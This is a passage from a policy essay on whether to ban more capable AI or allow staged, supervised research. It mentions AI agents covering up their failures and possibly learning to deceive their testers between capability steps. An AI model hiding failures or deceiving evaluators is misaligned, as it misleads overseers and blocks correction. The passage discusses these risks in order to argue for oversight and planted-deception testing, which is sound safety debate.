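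Supporters of a ban can reply that existing models have plenty of faults left to fix. Nobody has yet found a way to stop agents from covering up their failures, so researchers could work on that for some time without building anything more capable. And if Cohen and colleagues are right, building a dangerous agent to study it is the most important experiment to prevent.

That is a good reason to pause at the present level, but a weaker reason to stay there permanently, since a method that works on today's agents may fail on more capable ones. Legislators could instead allow supervised research to advance in steps. Researchers would have to show that their methods detected deliberately planted deception at one level of ability before anyone trained a model at the next. Each step would add evidence for or against the scientific consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence requires. An agent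 might still learn to deceive its testers between steps, so the steps would have to be small and the researchers willing to stop.
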